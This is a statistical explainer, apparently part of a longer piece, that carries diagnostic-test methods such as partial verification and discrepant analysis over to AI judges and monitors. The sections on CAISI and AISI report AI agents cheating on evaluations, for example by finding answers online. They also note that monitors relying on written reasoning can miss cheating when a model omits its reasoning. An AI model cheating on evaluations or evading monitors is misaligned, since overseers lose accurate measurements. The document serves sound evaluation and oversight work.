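The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, covers both practices in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A reference standard is the best available method for deciding whether a patient has a condition. In partial verification, researchers apply the reference standard to only some patients, often those with a positive first test.

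Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 responses, in which a judge flagged 83. If a reliable reader checks every flag and nothing else, the team knows this much:

| | Real failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag (checked) | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| No flag (not checked) | unknown | unknown | 917 |

The team can tell that 54% of the flags were correct and that at least 4.5% of the responses are failures. It can't calculate the judge's sensitivity because it doesn't know how many failures there are in total. If the team applied the usual formulas to the checked responses alone, the judge would seem to have flagged all 45 failures and all 38 harmless responses, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Any judge would get the same figures, because only flagged responses were checked.

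Checking some unflagged responses helps, but the usual formulas still give the wrong answer. Suppose the reader also checks a random 183 of the unflagged responses, about a fifth, and finds one failure. The usual formulas give a sensitivity of 45 out of 46 (98%) and a specificity of 182 out of 220 (83%), but the true figures are 90% and 96%. The FDA calls this verification bias, and an analyst can remove it by giving each checked but unflagged response extra weight to represent the unchecked ones.

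### Checking only the disagreements

Researchers developed discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, to try to evaluate new tests fairly. They used to judge chlamydia tests against culture, which means growing the bacterium from a specimen. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) explains that a positive culture is almost always right, but culture misses some infections. When a better test detects those infections, its positive results look like false positives.

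Researchers therefore ran both tests on every specimen and used a third test, the resolver, only where the first two disagreed. If the resolver contradicted the older test, they changed the older test's result to match. Then they recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity from the revised results.

The FDA gives an example with 220 patients. The last two columns show their true condition, which researchers using discrepant analysis would know only for the nine patients in the middle rows.

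| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A perfect resolver agrees with the new test on 8 of the 9 disputed patients. The researchers move 5 patients to the first row and 3 to the last, which changes the new test's results as follows:

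| | Compared with the older test | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% (40 of 44) | 97.8% (45 of 46) | 86.3% (44 of 51) |
| Specificity | 97.2% (171 of 176) | 100% (174 of 174) | 99.4% (168 of 169) |

The new test misses 7 of the 51 patients with the condition. Discrepant analysis finds only one of those errors, because the older test also missed the other six and nobody checked the patients on whom the tests agreed. It also counts one false positive as correct because both tests made the same error.

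### Settling disagreements with a coin

The revised figures can't be worse than the original ones, because no patient can move from agreement to disagreement. A disagreement becomes an agreement when the resolver agrees with the new test, and the table stays the same when it agrees with the older test.

The FDA points out that even tossing a coin to settle the disagreements would improve the apparent agreement. In its example, the coin would favour the new test, on average, for 2.5 of the 5 patients in the second row and 2 of the 4 in the third. Apparent sensitivity would rise from 90.9% to about 95.5%, and apparent specificity from 97.2% to about 98.6%. A coin toss gives no information about the patients, so an improvement after discrepant analysis is not in itself evidence that the new test is good.

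Rerunning the new test to resolve disagreements can be worse than tossing a coin. If the new test gave the same answer 90% of the time, 90% of the disagreements would be resolved in its favor, and its apparent sensitivity in this example would be about 99%. An evaluation team would make the same mistake if it settled disagreements between two AI judges by rerunning one of them. The FDA says that resolving disagreements by repeating either test provides no useful information about performance.

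### The dispute over the bias

Researchers had used discrepant analysis since at least 1984, but Alonzo and Pepe trace the first published concerns to a 1996 paper by Hadgu. Hadgu objected that the method exaggerates the accuracy of the test under evaluation, and that the test's own results help determine which patients count as infected. The second objection would apply even if the bias were small.

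Calculations by Miller, by Hadgu, and by Lipman and Astles showed that with a perfect resolver, the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity are too high. The reason is clear from a few counts. Let F be the number of infected patients the new test finds, m the number that it alone misses, x the number that both tests miss, and y the number of uninfected patients that both tests flag. The true sensitivity is

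F / (F + m + x),

while discrepant analysis gives

(F + y) / (F + y + m).

Leaving x out of the denominator raises the estimate, and so does adding y to both the numerator and the denominator. For specificity, let N be the number of uninfected patients the new test clears and w the number of uninfected patients only the new test flags. The true specificity is N / (N + w + y), but discrepant analysis gives (N + x) / (N + x + w), which is also too high. In the FDA's example, F is 44, m is 1, x is 6, y is 1, N is 168 and w is 0.

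If most patients are uninfected, N is far larger than x and y, so the error in specificity is small. But F may not be much larger than x, so the error in sensitivity can be large.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, found that discrepant analysis produced only a small bias in specificity when the reference test, culture, missed a substantial number of infections and the new test may have been more sensitive. This bias was generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. They were more cautious about the sensitivity estimate, because its accuracy depended critically on how culture had classified the specimens. They also showed that an imperfect resolver can make the biases larger. Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about resolvers that make the same kinds of error as the new test.

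In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1999) rejected the conclusion about specificity. Hadgu used what the paper calls a typical published example to argue that the method could overstate both sensitivity and specificity by enough to matter clinically. Even a small error in specificity can matter in mass screening. If 1% of 100,000 people are infected, a test with 99% specificity produces 990 false positives and one with 98% produces 1,980.

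Alonzo and Pepe compare the methods on real data from 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. Researchers assessed an immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect molecules from the bacterium, against culture. The resolver was PCR, which copies the bacterium's DNA. The immunoassay and culture disagreed on 10 specimens and were both negative on 294.

| Standard for infection | Immunoassay's sensitivity | Immunoassay's specificity |
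|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Culture or PCR positive | 82.8% | 99.0% |

The last row uses Alonzo and Pepe's alternative standard, which doesn't depend on the immunoassay's result. It requires PCR on all the culture-negative specimens, including the 294 that were negative on both tests. Two of those 294 were positive by PCR. If nine had been positive, the immunoassay's sensitivity would have been 66.7%. Even if half of them had been positive, its specificity would still have been 98%.

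These data support Green and colleagues on specificity and Hadgu on sensitivity, as far as culture and PCR together can identify infections. Sensitivity matters more to an evaluator who wants to know how many dangerous responses a judge misses.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, conclude that resolving disagreements can move an estimate closer to the truth or further from it. In the FDA's example, it made the sensitivity estimate less accurate and the specificity estimate more accurate. In an invented example by Hawkins and colleagues, the new test's sensitivity is 90% when measured against the older test. Perfect checks on random samples from all four combinations of the two tests' results give about 95.6%. Resolving only the disagreements would give about 98.6%, which is closer to 95.6% than the original 90% is.

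Researchers can't tell which situation they are in without checking some of the cases on which the tests agree. If they check a random sample of those cases, they can estimate sensitivity properly and no longer need discrepant analysis. This practical argument against the method seems stronger than any general claim about the size of the bias.

The FDA advises companies not to use discrepant resolution. Its guidance, which is not legally binding, calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the original bias. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a reference standard. Researchers can get unbiased estimates only if they apply a reference standard to the disagreements and to at least some of the cases on which the tests agree.

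Researchers can still report how the disagreements turned out, as long as they leave the original table unchanged. If they check the disagreements against a reference standard, the results show which test is right more often, but not by how much. Two recent studies do this. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports its investigation of disagreements but calculates performance from the original results. *Diagnostic accuracy of LiquidArray MTB-XDR VER1.0* (2024), a study of a tuberculosis test, puts its repeat results in supplementary tables.

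### When a model screens transcripts

Teams that evaluate AI systems often have thousands of transcripts, many too long for people to read. A model reads them all, and people review only the ones it flags. This is partial verification, with human judgement as the reference standard. A team would be doing discrepant analysis if it compared a new AI judge with its old one, had people settle only the disagreements, and then recalculated the new judge's accuracy.

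The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre, screens transcripts for cheating, such as an agent finding a task's answer online. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models read each transcript and report any cheating they find, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI's published results count a detection when the average confidence is at least 5. A transcript rated 9, 3 and 2 would average 4.7 and would not count.

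CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how people checked the models that reviewed transcripts. CAISI started with "overzealous" reviewers, which it might tell to flag any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the transcripts that early versions flagged and refined the instructions based on what they found. They also looked for borderline cases where the models disagreed, and clarified the rules. This use of disagreements is sound because CAISI was using them to improve the instructions, not to recalculate a reviewer's accuracy.

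Starting with overzealous reviewers also makes sense, because people can remove false alarms from the flagged transcripts but won't see cheating that the reviewers missed. However, CAISI does not describe checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts for missed cheating. It does warn that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If one transcript in 500 contained cheating, a random sample of 50 would contain no cheating about 90% of the time. Even so, a sample with no cheating would let evaluators put an upper bound on how common missed cheating is, which they can't do from the flagged transcripts alone.

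CAISI recommends storing the labels from human review and using them to test later versions of the system. If those labels come only from transcripts that an earlier version flagged, the test will overstate how much cheating later versions catch. Suppose 100 transcripts contain cheating and the first version flags 80 of them. A second version flags 76 of those 80, but only 4 of the other 20. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but its true sensitivity is 80%, the same as the first version's.

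The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses a model to screen for cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions in cybersecurity tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had identified. Staff also review transcripts by hand for all of AISI's published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. AISI does not say whether people confirmed each of the monitor's flags or read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

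Testing the monitor on known examples is better than assuming it misses nothing, but the result depends on how people found those examples. The FDA warns about a similar problem in medicine called spectrum bias, in which a study leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose and so makes a test look too accurate. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of obvious cheating and 40% of subtle cheating. If half of the real cheating is subtle, the monitor's true sensitivity is 67.5%, but testing it only on obvious examples would give an estimate of 95%.

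AISI calls its results lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some attempts. But the estimates are lower bounds only if the monitor's false flags don't outnumber the attempts it misses. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or 141 flags per 1,000 runs. The monitor would produce the same 141 flags if the model cheated in 107 runs and the monitor caught 96 of these but also flagged 45 honest runs. The true rate would then be 10.7%. AISI worked to reduce false positives, so its monitor may well do better, but people would have to check a sample of the flags to find out.

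An earlier case study by AISI covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each. People first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, then used keyword searches and another model to look for the problems they had noticed. They also examined the length of all the transcripts and found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was weak evidence of its ability.

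Because the readers started with failed attempts, they were less likely to notice a fault that let an agent pass when it shouldn't have. AISI did look for transcripts too short to contain a real solution, and found none. It assumed the scanning model's labels were accurate, and said a better procedure would sample transcripts so that it could put statistical bounds on how common each problem is. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build and validate such scanners.

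### What reviewed flags leave unknown

Suppose a monitor screens 2,000 runs and flags 120. Human reviewers check all 120 and confirm 90 failures. The table shows three possibilities for the 1,880 runs that nobody reviewed, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Failures among unflagged runs | True failure rate | Monitor's sensitivity | Monitor's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 90% | 98.4% |
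| 90 | 9.0% | 50% | 98.4% |
| 360 | 22.5% | 20% | 98.1% |

The review gives the same result in all three cases, with 75% of the flags confirmed and a confirmed failure rate of 4.5%. It estimates the specificity fairly well because harmless runs far outnumber failures, but it tells us almost nothing about the true failure rate or the monitor's sensitivity. Reviewing the 120 flags again with more or better reviewers would not improve either estimate. A random audit of 200 unflagged runs would distinguish the three cases, since it would find about 1, 10 and 38 failures on average, respectively.

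Screening two models with the same monitor makes their confirmed failure rates comparable only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's failures. If both models fail in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 90% of one model's failures and 45% of the other's, people will confirm failure rates of 9% and 4.5%. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may catch less cheating by models whose reasoning is missing or incomplete. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote out any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating.

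The same problem affects comparisons before and after a safety fix. Suppose a model fails in 100 runs both before and after the fix, but the fix makes its failures harder to recognise, so the number the monitor catches drops from 90 to 60. People would confirm a third fewer failures, even though the model fails just as often.

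## What changes when there are many reruns

A clinic usually repeats a test only once or twice because each repeat takes time and often another sample, whereas an AI evaluator can rerun a flagged prompt twenty times overnight. The extra runs provide more information, but under the simplest rules for combining the results, they also make one kind of error more likely.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a harmless prompt on 5% of runs, independently each time. The team reruns each flagged prompt and confirms the flag if the judge flags any rerun. With two reruns, 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.5%, of harmless prompts end with a confirmed flag. With 20 reruns, the share is 3.2%. It approaches 5% as the team adds reruns, because the judge will eventually repeat its mistake on each prompt it wrongly flagged.

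Clearing a flag at the first passing rerun has the opposite problem. A prompt that fails half the time passes at least one of five reruns about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Even a prompt that fails 90% of the time has a 41% chance of losing its flag within five reruns and an 88% chance within 20.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies the same problem in software that writes an answer, checks it and tries again until an answer passes. On a task the software can't solve, each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If that chance is at least cₜ in round t, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the software will release a wrong answer within T rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Σcₜ). At 1% per round, this lower bound is 63% after 100 rounds. The result doesn't require the rounds to be independent.

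### Counting how many reruns fail

A team can avoid both extremes by keeping a flag only if at least k of n reruns fail. Fanshawe and colleagues call this a majority rule if k is more than half of n, and a unanimity rule if k equals n. A unanimity rule is the same as clearing a flag as soon as one rerun passes. The table shows the share of first-run flags that would survive on three kinds of prompt, again assuming independent runs.

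| Flag survives if | Harmless, but flagged on 5% of runs | Fails on 20% of runs | Fails on 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 5 reruns fails | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| At least 2 of 5 fail | 2.3% | 26% | 81% |
| At least 3 of 5 fail (majority) | 0.1% | 5.8% | 50% |
| All 5 fail (unanimity) | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 3.1% |
| Any of 20 fails | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 20 fail | 7.5% | 79% | over 99.9% |
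| At least 11 of 20 fail (majority) | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 41% |

The majority rule removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears most prompts that fail 20% of the time, and more reruns make this worse. As n grows, the share of reruns that fail gets close to the prompt's failure probability. The rule then clears prompts whose failure probability is below k/n, which is about 50% for a majority rule, and confirms those above it. A prompt that fails 40% of the time would usually be cleared, though few safety teams would accept a model that helps with a dangerous request that often.

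Many reruns are most useful when k/n lies between the judge's false-flag rate and the lowest failure probability the team wants to catch. Requiring at least 11 failures in 100 reruns keeps only about 1% of the false flags but 99% of the flags on prompts that fail 20% of the time. Fanshawe and colleagues describe Lau's work on choosing n and k to keep both kinds of error within set limits, first for independent tests and later for dependent ones. In Lau's setting, however, everyone takes all n tests, not only people whose first result is positive.

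### Errors that recur on every rerun

The table assumes that all harmless prompts have the same chance of a false flag. Suppose instead that the judge always misreads 2% of them and makes random mistakes on 5% of runs of the rest. If a flag requires all n runs to fail, the share of harmless prompts that end with one is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05ⁿ.

The false alarm rate is 6.9% after one run, 2.2% after two and 2.01% after three, and it never falls below 2%. An evaluator who knew only the 6.9% and assumed independence would expect 0.5% after two runs and 0.03% after three. Shared errors cause 29% of the remaining false alarms after one run and 89% after two, so a third run can remove few of them.

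Agreement between reruns can hide this problem. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images, scored identical responses three times with the same AI judge and found very little variation. This shows only that the scoring had little random noise.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains that correct labels are needed to find a judge's stable errors, and that several wordings of its instructions are needed to find out whether its verdicts depend on the wording. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists, using answers built so that the correct verdicts were known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those present. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from 5 of the 130 checklist lines. Rewriting those five lines would probably help more than another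 round of votes.

### How dependence changes the formulas

Two tests are dependent if, among people with the same true condition, the result of one helps to predict the result of the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sensitivities of the two tests and c₁ and c₂ their specificities. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures dependence among non-cases as

γ = P(both tests negative) − c₁c₂,

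which is the covariance of the two results. Let δ be the matching covariance among true cases, P(both tests positive) − s₁s₂. The accuracy of the combined result is then:

| | OR rule (either test positive) | AND rule (both positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂ − δ | s₁s₂ + δ |
| Specificity | c₁c₂ + γ | c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂ − γ |

With independent tests, γ and δ are zero. Positive dependence makes the OR rule more specific and less sensitive than independence predicts, and the AND rule less specific and more sensitive. The effect is limited because γ can't exceed the smaller specificity minus c₁c₂, a bound used in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*.

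Data from an Oxford study of bowel-cancer testing, reported in Fanshawe and colleagues, show how large the dependence between repeat tests can be. The first stool test had a specificity of 90.1%. If a second test were equally specific and independent of the first, about 81% (0.901²) of patients without cancer would test negative twice, but 86% did (1,122 of 1,299).

Part of the gap exists because the second test happened to be slightly more specific, at 0.915, which raises the prediction under independence to 0.824. The remaining 0.040 is γ, the part due to dependence, and it is about half its maximum possible value. Dividing γ by √[c₁(1 − c₁)c₂(1 − c₂)] gives a correlation of 0.479.

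The same 0.040 has a much larger effect under the AND rule, where dependence accounts for about 52 of the 63 false positives that recurred. The test detects blood in the stool, which can have causes other than cancer, so some of these patients would probably keep testing positive.

A repeat test therefore performs worst on the patients selected for retesting. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests are dependent, the accuracy of the second varies with the result of the first. In the Oxford data, the second test was positive for 49% of the cancer-free patients whose first test was positive, compared with 4% of those whose first test was negative.

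The evidence on sensitivity is much weaker. Under independence, the OR rule should find 99% of cancers. It found 90%, but there were only ten cancers, so the difference is due to one that both tests missed. Fanshawe and colleagues suggest that analysts without data on repeats try several correlations. Correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give predicted specificities of 0.834, 0.856 and 0.878.

### Why a different judge helps more than another rerun

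A different judge may not share the first one's errors. If the judge that always misreads 2% of harmless prompts has to flag a prompt twice, it still falsely flags 2.2% of harmless prompts. If a second judge has the same overall false-flag rate, 6.9%, but its errors are independent of the first judge's, requiring both to flag a prompt lowers the false-flag rate to 0.5%.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors recur. They asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers, sampled each judge's verdict several times, and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

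The formula for predicting a vote's accuracy assumes that the judge's chance of being right varies from question to question, following a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s. Here p is the judge's average accuracy, ρ is the error correlation and s = 1/ρ − 1. For a judge with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives about 81% for a majority of five votes, compared with 94% if the votes were independent. On LLMBar, the formula's predictions were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points.

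Yang and colleagues also report that the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This small gain can't be attributed to correlation between the votes, because a judge that is right less than half the time would get worse with more independent votes.

Different judges do better, but they share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes,

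k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. By the same formula, nine votes from one of the MiniMax judges would be worth about 1.4, and nine from a Qwen3 judge barely more than 1. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a second judge is worth much more than a second vote from the first.

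Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so it is debatable whether some of the mismatches are errors.

Shared errors may be most common where the first judge is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models the cases that a cheaper kind of AI judge had got wrong most confidently. The language models repeated the mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected from their general tendencies. Some of these cases may have wrong labels, which would make every judge look mistaken. If the labels are right, another AI judge is least likely to correct the first when the first judge's confidence makes a second opinion seem unnecessary.

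The choice of second judge therefore matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge models from other developers, then had GPT-4o rescore 250 of the responses. It drew them evenly from all the models and prompt types, so the check also covered responses that Claude had called safe.

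When two judges disagree, either one could be right. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often disagree about the same input, and that how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion. If a team clears every flag that a second judge rejects, it will also clear some real failures.

### Many evaluations and model versions

A developer who runs many evaluations has many chances to get a false alarm. If 100 evaluations each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The 100 evaluations might be a single set of tests, or 20 evaluations on each of five versions of a model.

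With 100 evaluations and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, the expected number of false alarms is one, whether or not the errors are independent. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 60 tests at a 5% error limit produce an average of three false positives when there is no real effect. Dependence affects how the alarms cluster. If one fault in the judge set off all 100 evaluations together, the chance of any false alarm would be only 1%, but the team would get 100 at once. Similarly, five versions of a model can all fail a test because of one wrong answer key, and the repeated failures would make the result look well supported.

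Rerunning each flagged evaluation in full, and keeping the flag only if the second score also crosses the threshold, reduces the 63% to about 1% if the errors are independent. But if a single run would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, this rule would catch it only 64% of the time.

Another option is to make each evaluation's error limit stricter. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across m evaluations to at most α by giving each one a limit of α/m. The Šidák correction uses a slightly higher limit, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that Šidák's formula is valid for independent tests, while Bonferroni's holds under any dependence. For 100 evaluations and an overall limit of 5%, the Šidák limit is 0.0513% and the Bonferroni limit is 0.05%, so a team gains almost nothing by assuming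 independence.

With a stricter limit on false alarms, an evaluation needs more data or will miss more models with unacceptable failure rates. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that keeping a 5% overall limit across 40 comparisons takes about 2.1 times as many test questions per comparison. Suppose instead that the evaluation is fixed at 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 1% is acceptable. Flagging the model at 19 or more failures keeps false alarms below 1% and catches a model with a 2% failure rate about 62% of the time. Keeping false alarms below 0.05% requires a threshold of 23 failures, which catches the same model only about 28% of the time.

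That may be acceptable if a single false alarm would stop a release. If flagged results only go to a human reviewer, the team could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. This allows more false alarms in total but misses fewer real problems.

### Repeated looks at the same evaluation

A team can also create many chances for a wrong result within one evaluation by checking the score as runs accumulate and stopping when it likes the result. Stopping as soon as the score rises above the threshold produces more false alarms, while rerunning until the score falls below the threshold produces more missed failures.

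In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect. They tested each trial's results 20 times as patients enrolled, with a 2.5% error limit each time, and 14.8% of the trials wrongly found a benefit in at least one test. Twenty separate trials would have had a 40% chance of at least one false finding. Repeated tests of one trial carry less risk because successive tests share most of their data.

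For the same reason, limits for repeated looks don't have to be as strict as Bonferroni's. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, a guide to website experiments, lists the limit needed at every look to keep the overall error at 5%. With one early look before the final analysis, the limit is 2.9%, compared with 2.5% under Bonferroni. With ten early looks, it is 1.0%, compared with 0.45%.

Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method saves most of the allowed error rate for the end. In Sokolova and Sokolov's version with 20 looks, the first look required a difference of 9.6 standard errors and the last required about 2.1, close to the 1.96 for a trial with a single look. Trials then rarely stop early, but a full-length trial loses little of its ability to detect a real effect.

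*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to AI benchmarks, adding questions in batches and testing after each batch. The method assumes that observations are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normal, and that the team fixes the maximum number of tests in advance. Selective rerunning breaks the independence assumption, because the first results determine which prompts supply the later data. A stricter significance threshold can't correct the resulting bias in a pooled failure rate, so the new batches have to come from all the prompts or a random sample of them.

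If a team can't plan in advance when it will check its results, it can use an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. Sokolova and Sokolov explain it as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the treatment has no effect. If the claim is true, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, however often anyone checks.

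The same idea works for a single prompt. Suppose the team wants to flag prompts that fail more than 5% of the time, with a 5% limit on false alarms. It starts each prompt at 1, multiplies by 4.8 after a failure and by 0.8 after a pass, and flags the prompt if the total reaches 20. At a failure probability of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. A prompt that fails, passes twice and then fails twice more reaches 70.8 and is flagged. The limit holds for any stopping rule that uses past results, so the team can stop after one run on prompts that pass and continue only with those that fail, as long as it counts the first run.

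This flexibility makes real effects harder to detect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with a real treatment effect, the e-value detected it in 72.3% of trials and the O'Brien–Fleming method in 86.1%. Detection also depends on the size of the bet. The multipliers above suit a prompt that fails about a quarter of the time. For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, the total would tend to shrink, so the team would usually miss it.

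Bayesian methods use a posterior probability, which combines the data with a prior belief. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that this probability remains valid whatever rule ended the data collection. A valid posterior can still lead to many false positives, because it describes what to believe given the prior and all the data, not how often the procedure errs when there is no effect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, stopping as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5% gave false positives in 13.5% of the trials with no effect. A team that has promised a particular false-alarm rate therefore has to check it separately, and in that simulation the threshold had to rise to about 99.8%.

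Analysing the same data in several ways also makes false positives more likely. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), AI analysts tried ten ways of adjusting the results of experiments with no real effect. They reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, instead of the intended 5%. When they had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. A safety team that rewrites its judge's instructions after seeing a flag should likewise test the new instructions on new responses.

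These limits cover only the errors their assumptions allow for. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested a related alarm method on real forecasts that broke its assumptions, and the method raised an alarm in all 135 runs. The paper recommends counting alarms on data known to be clean before relying on such a method. The prompt-level bet also fails when runs share an error. If the judge misreads a harmless prompt every time, the total reaches 23 after two runs, and the prompt is falsely flagged.

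## Statistical corrections for selective retesting

An evaluator who has rerun only the flagged prompts can still estimate the failure rate from the first-run results, which cover every prompt. In the 1,000-prompt example, this gives the correct 5.9% on average. The method needs no weights or fitted curves, but the first-run results must have been saved before the reruns replaced them.

The reruns help show how precise this estimate is. For a fixed set of N prompts, the standard error of the first score is √(E[p(1 − p)]/N). On any one rerun, about 34 of the 59 flagged prompts pass, so E[p(1 − p)] is about 0.034 and the standard error is 0.58 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 4.8% to 7.0%. Without reruns, the evaluator would have to use the usual formula, √(0.059 × 0.941/1,000), which gives 0.75 percentage points. That figure is larger because it also includes variation from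 the choice of prompts.

### Fitting a curve to the failure probabilities

Reruns of flagged prompts also show how much failure probability varies between prompts. The share of prompts flagged times the share of reruns that fail gives the mean squared failure probability, E[p²], which in the example is 0.059 × 0.425, or about 0.025. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.059², leaves a variance of 0.0216, or a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

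To draw further conclusions, the evaluator can assume that the failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). Among prompts that have failed once, the average chance of failing again is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). Setting these two expressions equal to 0.059 and 0.425 gives a ≈ 0.093 and b ≈ 1.48.

The fitted curve gives an estimate for each prompt. A prompt with f failures in m runs has an estimated failure probability of

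(a + f)/(a + b + m).

A prompt that passed its only run gets an estimated failure rate of 3.6% instead of 0%. One that failed the first run and two of five reruns gets 41% instead of 50%. These estimates average 5.9% over all 1,000 prompts, whereas the raw shares averaged 3.1%.

This method assumes that a prompt's runs are independent, that its failure probability stays the same from run to run, and that a beta curve describes how that probability varies across prompts. The last assumption is false in the example, where every prompt fails either 1% or 50% of the time. The curve has the right mean and variance, but it puts 20% of prompts above a 5% limit when the true share is 10%. It predicts that 161 prompts would fail at least once in six runs, close to the true average of 151, but for 100 runs it predicts 344 when the true average is 671. The 100-run prediction is too low because a beta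 curve with such a small value of a puts most failure probabilities very near zero, when 900 of the prompts fail 1% of the time.

The fit is more accurate on real data, though it again predicts too few failing prompts. A beta curve fitted to Broadwater and Broadwater's five-run results predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 runs for Qwen 2.5 7B, and they counted 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, it predicts about 210, and they counted 290.

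### Weighting by the chance of a rerun

If the team also reruns some of the prompts that passed, it can estimate the failure rate from the reruns without assuming any curve. Suppose it reruns every flagged prompt and a random 10% of the other 941. Each rerun prompt then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being chosen, and the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ ȳᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the rerun prompts, ȳᵢ is the share of prompt i's reruns that failed, and πᵢ is the chance that the team would rerun it.

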